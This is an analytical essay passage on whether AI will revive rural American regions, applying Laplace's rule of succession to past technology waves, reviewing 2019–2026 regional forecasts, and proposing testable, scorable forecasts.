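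For AI and rural regions, a forecaster might count five waves of technology: telecommunications in the 1970s, computers in the 1980s, the internet in the 1990s, broadband after that, and telework in the pandemic. Suppose that a wave succeeds if it brings a lasting rise in population or jobs to most rural counties, and that none of the five did. The raw success rate is zero, but five failures cannot prove that a sixth attempt is impossible. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed deals with this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

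probability of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With no successes in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/7 chance of success in the next case, or 14 percent. Counting telework as a success raises that to 2/7, or 29 percent. One reason to count it is that migration to rural areas jumped when telework did and has stayed above its old level. But fully remote work probably explains at most half of the people rural areas have recently gained from metropolitan areas, and about half of all rural counties are still shrinking. This one debatable judgment doubles the estimate, and other choices change it even more.

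| How the forecaster counts | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology revived most rural counties | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| The same, but telework counts as a success | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The five waves are really one long wave | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The rural population rose, for whatever reason | 4 | 5 | 71% |

The count in the last row comes from judging the broadband wave by the 2010s, the only decade of rural population loss. That count is wrong because much of the growth in the other periods came from factories, prisons, retirement and immigration. But a careless forecaster could easily make the same count and conclude that AI will probably revive the countryside.

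The third row is more defensible because the five waves are not independent cases. The early internet ran over telephone lines, and telework needed broadband. Some forecasters contributed to more than one wave, including Toffler, who wrote about the electronic cottage in 1980 and about networks in the 1990s. Above all, the advantages of cities worked against the same counties throughout, and if that one cause produced all five failures, they are closer to one observation than to five.

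Statisticians roughly correct for correlation between cases by treating n cases with an average correlation of r as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the five waves count as about 1.7 independent cases, and Laplace's rule gives the next wave a 27 percent chance of success even if none of the five succeeded.

That figure is higher because Laplace's rule starts from 50 percent and less evidence moves the estimate less, so it is not evidence in AI's favor. Fifty percent is far too high a starting point for a change that would undo a century of migration. A forecaster who starts from 10 percent, and gives that starting point the same weight as two cases, ends up at about 3 percent with no successes and 17 percent if telework counts as a success. Before considering anything specific to AI, a 5 to 25 percent chance that technology causes a broad rural revival seems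 fair.

The historical record is also mixed for the view that big cities will take all the gains. Most of the largest cities lost people in the 1970s, and their centers lost people again after 2020. If cities gained on the rest of the country in three of the five waves, Laplace's rule gives them a 57 percent chance of doing so in the next one. If the 1990s are judged by migration, on which rural areas did better, rather than by pay, the count falls to two waves and the chance to 43 percent.

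### Why AI might break the pattern

Earlier technologies connected people with distant experts, who still had limited time and charged for it. AI can supply some of the expertise itself, which should help most where experts are scarce. Suppose an answer to a technical question costs a city firm $500 and a rural firm $1,500, including travel and delay, and AI cuts the price to $50 for both. The rural firm saves $1,450 per question and the city firm saves $450. But if the rural firm has 10 such questions a year and the city firm has 40, the city firm saves more in total, $18,000 against $14,500. Which firm saves more depends on what kind of business each does and whether its staff know what to ask, and the old forecasters left out both factors.

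A bolder argument is that AI could replace colleagues, while earlier technologies only helped them work together from a distance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that teams of only a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. He also predicts that single individuals will create billion-dollar companies. A founder who hires almost nobody has little use for a large labor market and needs less money from investors, so two of a small town's main disadvantages would shrink.

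In the earlier example of inventors, leaving the city reduced output by 13 percent because a distant colleague was half as useful as a nearby one. Suppose an inventor has 100 colleagues and AI does the work of 400 more, wherever the inventor lives. Moving away would leave the inventor with the equivalent of 450 colleagues instead of 500, and output would fall by about 2 percent.

But AI might instead make each human colleague more useful. An inventor who left would then still lose 13 percent of output, but of a larger output. If that output doubled from $120,000 to $240,000, the inventor would lose about $31,000 a year by leaving, compared with $15,500 before. The old dispute over whether technology substitutes for meetings or complements them now applies to colleagues. The home addresses of people who run these tiny companies would be good early evidence. If most of them stay in San Francisco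 with hardly any staff, something other than colleagues is keeping them there.

AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies. Appel and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities, and that the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Most rural households already have the phones and connections that AI runs on, so it will be harder to blame late network access this time. But access was probably never the main obstacle, and rural people still use AI much less than city people.

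The strongest reason for thinking that AI is different from earlier technologies is not encouraging for rural regions. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) calls AI a "general labor substitute" that will also be good at the new jobs people would otherwise move into. He contrasts this with farming. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and as machines took over the work, people found jobs in factories and then offices. He was describing a change in occupations, but it also accounts for much of the countryside's population loss, because the new jobs were mostly in towns and people moved to take them.

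If AI replaced office workers as the combine harvester replaced farmhands, cities would have the most to lose. The displaced office workers would not necessarily move to the country, just as displaced farmhands did not necessarily stay there. Some might move if the remaining work were physical and rural areas had more of it. Amodei doubts that physical work will be safe for long, because machines already do much of it and AI should speed up the development of robots.

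### Why AI might concentrate the gains further

The gains from AI may go mainly to its owners. Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and firms that build on their products together earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. At Davos he described a "nightmare" in which 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, grow rich while everyone else falls behind, according to the technology news site Slashdot. *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* (Hoffman, 2026) reported a similar worry from Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading company Robinhood. Amodei gains when investors believe AI will be powerful, but this warning is unflattering to his industry.

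For a rural county, who owns the local employers may matter more than who owns the AI companies. Suppose an insurance office replaces $200,000 of wages with AI that costs $40,000 a year. If the owner lives in the county, $160,000 stays there as profit, although fewer people share it. If the owner is a company in Chicago, all $200,000 leaves. Most rural branch offices and call centers are owned by outside companies.

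The location of skilled workers is another reason to expect concentration. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports that 30 metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of American job postings related to AI. It also cites research by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that hiring for a new technology can take about 50 years to spread fully across the country, and that the places where the technology began keep its most skilled jobs for decades. On that timetable, rural areas would still be catching up in the 2070s.

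These figures cover people who build AI or have special skills in it, but most of a technology's gains usually go to its users. Detroit dominated carmaking for decades but did not stay rich, while cars changed life far beyond the city, including in farming counties. Concentrated hiring is good evidence of where AI engineers will live, but much weaker evidence of where farmers, nurses or accountants will become more productive.

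Places that start early may also learn faster. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) suggested that the benefits of early use could reinforce themselves, since people who had used Claude for longer got better results. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* extends the argument to whole regions. It predicts that workers in cities where many people use AI will experiment and learn from one another, while rural students who lack the practice will struggle to compete for jobs, and the most ambitious will leave. This is plausible because people in cities already learn this way. But each new model tends to require less skill to use, so a two-year head start may be worth little by the time others begin.

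### Forecasts since 2024

Expert opinion on which regions AI will hurt has partly reversed in seven years. Kelleher's *A.I. Could Widen Economic Disparity Between Urban and Rural Areas* (2019) reported a Brookings warning that AI would widen the gap between coastal cities and the heartland, where machines had already taken over many factory tasks. In March 2026, after the arrival of chatbots that write and program, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* forecast that the big technology hubs would lose the largest share of their jobs.

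Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, estimated that AI would put 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. It expects Silicon Valley to be hit hardest among major metropolitan areas and includes university towns such as Ithaca and Boulder among the 25 most vulnerable cities. Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana would lose the smallest shares of their jobs. The ranking covers every metropolitan and nonmetropolitan region, according to The Fletcher School's *Wired Belts Are New Rust Belts*.

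This is one of the few current forecasts with a place, a measure and a date, but Digital Planet deliberately left out new jobs for lack of good evidence. That makes the forecast hard to check. If Boston lost 8 percent of its jobs to AI and gained 9 percent in new ones, employment figures would show growth, and Digital Planet could still say it had been right about the losses. Its list of the most exposed jobs also draws on scores that other researchers published in 2018 and 2023, when AI could do far less.

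A month later, Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) forecast that major cities would gain the most and that industrial and rural areas might struggle to benefit. Both forecasts can be right. Suppose a big city starts with $100 billion of income and a rural region with $5 billion. If AI removes $8 billion of wages from the city and adds $15 billion in profits and new work, the city loses 8 percent of its original income but still ends up 7 percent richer. If the region loses $200 million and gains $100 million, it loses only 4 percent of its original income but ends up 2 percent poorer.

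A Nokia Bell Labs study rated many mid-sized cities that depended on a single industry among the places most at risk from AI, which conflicts with Digital Planet's ranking. Nokia's *Yes, AI will reshape American cities, but not equally* describes how the study matched more than 24,700 AI patents from 2015 to 2022 with nearly 18,000 work tasks. Most of the patents predate chatbots, and a patent shows what an inventor hoped a machine could do, which is even weaker evidence of layoffs than an exposure score.

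The Star's *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* (2024) reports a more hopeful study by the economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy. They expected AI to bring higher productivity and more people to metropolitan areas with educated workers, affordable housing and jobs that AI is less likely to replace. Their forecast improves on most of the older ones because it includes skills and housing costs. But the places they expected to gain are cities, so even if they are right, the result would be more like remote workers moving to cheaper cities than a rural revival.

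Official warnings are vaguer. In December 2024, the OECD said that AI could widen gaps in productivity and income between cities and rural areas, according to Global Government Forum's *Generative AI could worsen regional divides, OECD warns* (2024). *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, an opinion piece by Jick and Usher (2026), warns that towns could suffer as that steel city did if the country does not act. A warning can succeed by persuading governments to prevent the harm it describes, so it is unfair to judge it as a forecast, and wrong to cite it later as a forecast that came true.

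Many numerical forecasts leave out rural areas. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) raised its growth forecasts for 140 of the 150 large metropolitan areas it follows, and Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* sorts 195 metropolitan areas by their involvement in AI. In January, S&P Global (2026) forecast that the gap between the fastest- and slowest-growing U.S. regions would shrink in 2026 to one of the smallest in recent history. Economists can check this forecast within months, but it covers whole regions, and a narrower gap between the Midwest and the South could hide a wider one between Chicago and rural Illinois.

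| Forecaster | What should happen | When to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Star, on Abrahams and Levy | Educated, affordable metropolitan areas gain | Open-ended | Covers cities |
| Global Government Forum, on the OECD | Urban-rural gaps could widen | Open-ended | "Could" |
| Amodei | Wealth could concentrate in Silicon Valley | Open-ended | "Could" |
| S&P Global | Growth gaps between regions shrink | Early 2027 | Not about AI or rural areas |
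| Anthropic | Claude use per person evens out across states | 2031 to 2035 | Use is not a gain, and states mix city and country |
| Digital Planet | Technology hubs lose the largest share of jobs | 2028 to 2031 | Leaves out new jobs |
| Oxford Economics | Big cities gain, rural areas may struggle | Open-ended | No measure in the summary |
| Bolt | Data centers revive forgotten towns | Open-ended | Ignores how much money leaves the town |

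AI forecasts about rural areas tend to be the vaguest, and the ones that are easiest to check are not about rural incomes or jobs. Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he did not say where.

Most of the forecasts in the table also depend on how quickly AI improves. Bengio and colleagues thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A forecaster looking beyond 2028 would do better to give a separate forecast for each of these three paces than a single average.

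### Writing a forecast that can fail

The prediction that AI will revive rural America can't be tested because it has no date, no measure and no list of counties. A testable forecast might give a 15 percent probability that the 1,958 counties the government classed as nonmetropolitan in 2023 will hold a larger share of the US population in July 2035 than in July 2025, according to the estimates the Census Bureau publishes in 2036.

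With a fixed list, counties that grow stay in the count even if the government reclassifies them after the 2030 census. Naming the publication matters because the Census Bureau revises its estimates, and one revision changed a year's rural growth by a fifth. Using the share of the population sets a demanding test because the share can fall even while rural counties grow. Those counties held about 13.5 percent of Americans in July 2025, and if city and country both kept growing at that year's rates, the share would be about 13.1 percent by 2035. A forecaster who only wants to predict that rural areas will gain people should say so and give a much higher probability.

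The 15 percent estimate comes from the range suggested by earlier waves of technology, with some allowance for AI being different. Someone convinced that AI will replace colleagues could reasonably say 30 percent. Forecasters who would not bet at the odds their estimate implies should change it.

Even if the share rose, AI might not be the reason, so a second forecast should compare places. One such forecast would be that rural counties in the top quarter for AI use in 2026, excluding college towns, will add jobs at least 2 percentage points faster by 2031 than other rural counties that had been growing at the same rate before. The comparison has to match earlier growth because fast-growing counties might adopt AI sooner.

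People who expect AI to favor cities should also write down their forecasts. They could predict that the 30 metropolitan areas with most of the AI job postings will earn a larger share of American wages in 2031 than in 2025, using the same boundaries in both years. If that share fell while rural wages stagnated, the gains would have gone to other cities, and the forecasts of both rural revival and concentration in those 30 areas would have been wrong.

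A single result would be weak evidence of anyone's skill. If the population share does not rise, the forecaster who gave a rise a 15 percent chance gets a Brier score of about 0.02, and someone who said 50 percent gets 0.25. If it does rise, the scores are about 0.72 and 0.25. Separate forecasts for farming, recreation and manufacturing counties would provide more results to score, but fewer independent tests than forecasts, because a recession or a change in immigration policy would move most of the counties' shares together.
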